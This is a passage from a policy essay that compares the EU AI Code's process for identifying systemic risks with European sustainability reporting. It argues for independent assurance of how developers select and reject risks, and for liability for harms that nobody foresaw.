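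The EU's AI Code has a comparable process. The developer starts with broad categories of risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. From these it lists specific risks its model might pose, analyses their nature and causes, and decides which are *systemic*, meaning roughly that they come from the most advanced capabilities and could do significant harm on a large scale. It then adds the four risks named in the Code and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

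| | European sustainability reporting | EU AI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Where the list starts | Topics in the reporting standards | Five types of risk, with examples |
| Who selects from it | The company | The developer, except for four compulsory risks |
| Who checks the selection | An outside assurance firm | The EU's AI Office can, from the developer's report; outside assurance only "as appropriate" |
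| Who sees the result | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |

The main thing missing from the AI column is an independent opinion on the selection of risks. The Code requires outside evaluators in most cases, but they test the model for risks the developer has already identified. Any outside assurance about the process goes to the developer's board or a similar body.

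Such an opinion could be valuable. Suppose a developer lists 40 possible risks, rejects 31 and tests the other nine. It rejected emotional dependence, saying that "very few" users discuss their feelings with the model. The evaluator finds from the usage data that 8% do, which is 4 million people if the model has 50 million users. The evaluator can tell that the developer's reason was wrong without knowing how dangerous those conversations are.

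For this to work, the developer has to keep a list of the risks it rejected and why. The Code requires the developer's report to describe the selection process and justify the risks it identified, but doesn't expressly require it to list the ones it rejected. Europe's sustainability standards, as first adopted in 2023, went further on climate change, requiring a company that judged it immaterial to explain that conclusion in detail. AI developers could do the same for every risk they reject, with a confidential version of the explanation for dangers they shouldn't describe in public.

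An opinion on the process wouldn't cover a risk that nobody wrote down. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), assurance is possible only if the company has used suitable criteria. An evaluator who applied the same rule to AI would have to decline to confirm that a developer had tested "every material risk", because no criteria define "every". The evaluator could instead write: "The developer followed the Code's process and tested all nine risks it identified. Its records support its reasons for rejecting 30 others, but not for rejecting emotional dependence."

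Under this arrangement, the developer's management is responsible for selecting the risks, and the evaluator is responsible for the quality of its checks. If the process was badly designed, the people who wrote the Code are at fault. But even if all of them did their jobs well, a risk missing from the list could still kill people without anyone having broken the Code. Lawmakers could close that gap by making developers pay for certain harms whether or not anyone had foreseen them. Developers would then have a reason to keep looking for risks after finishing the list, although none could afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic.
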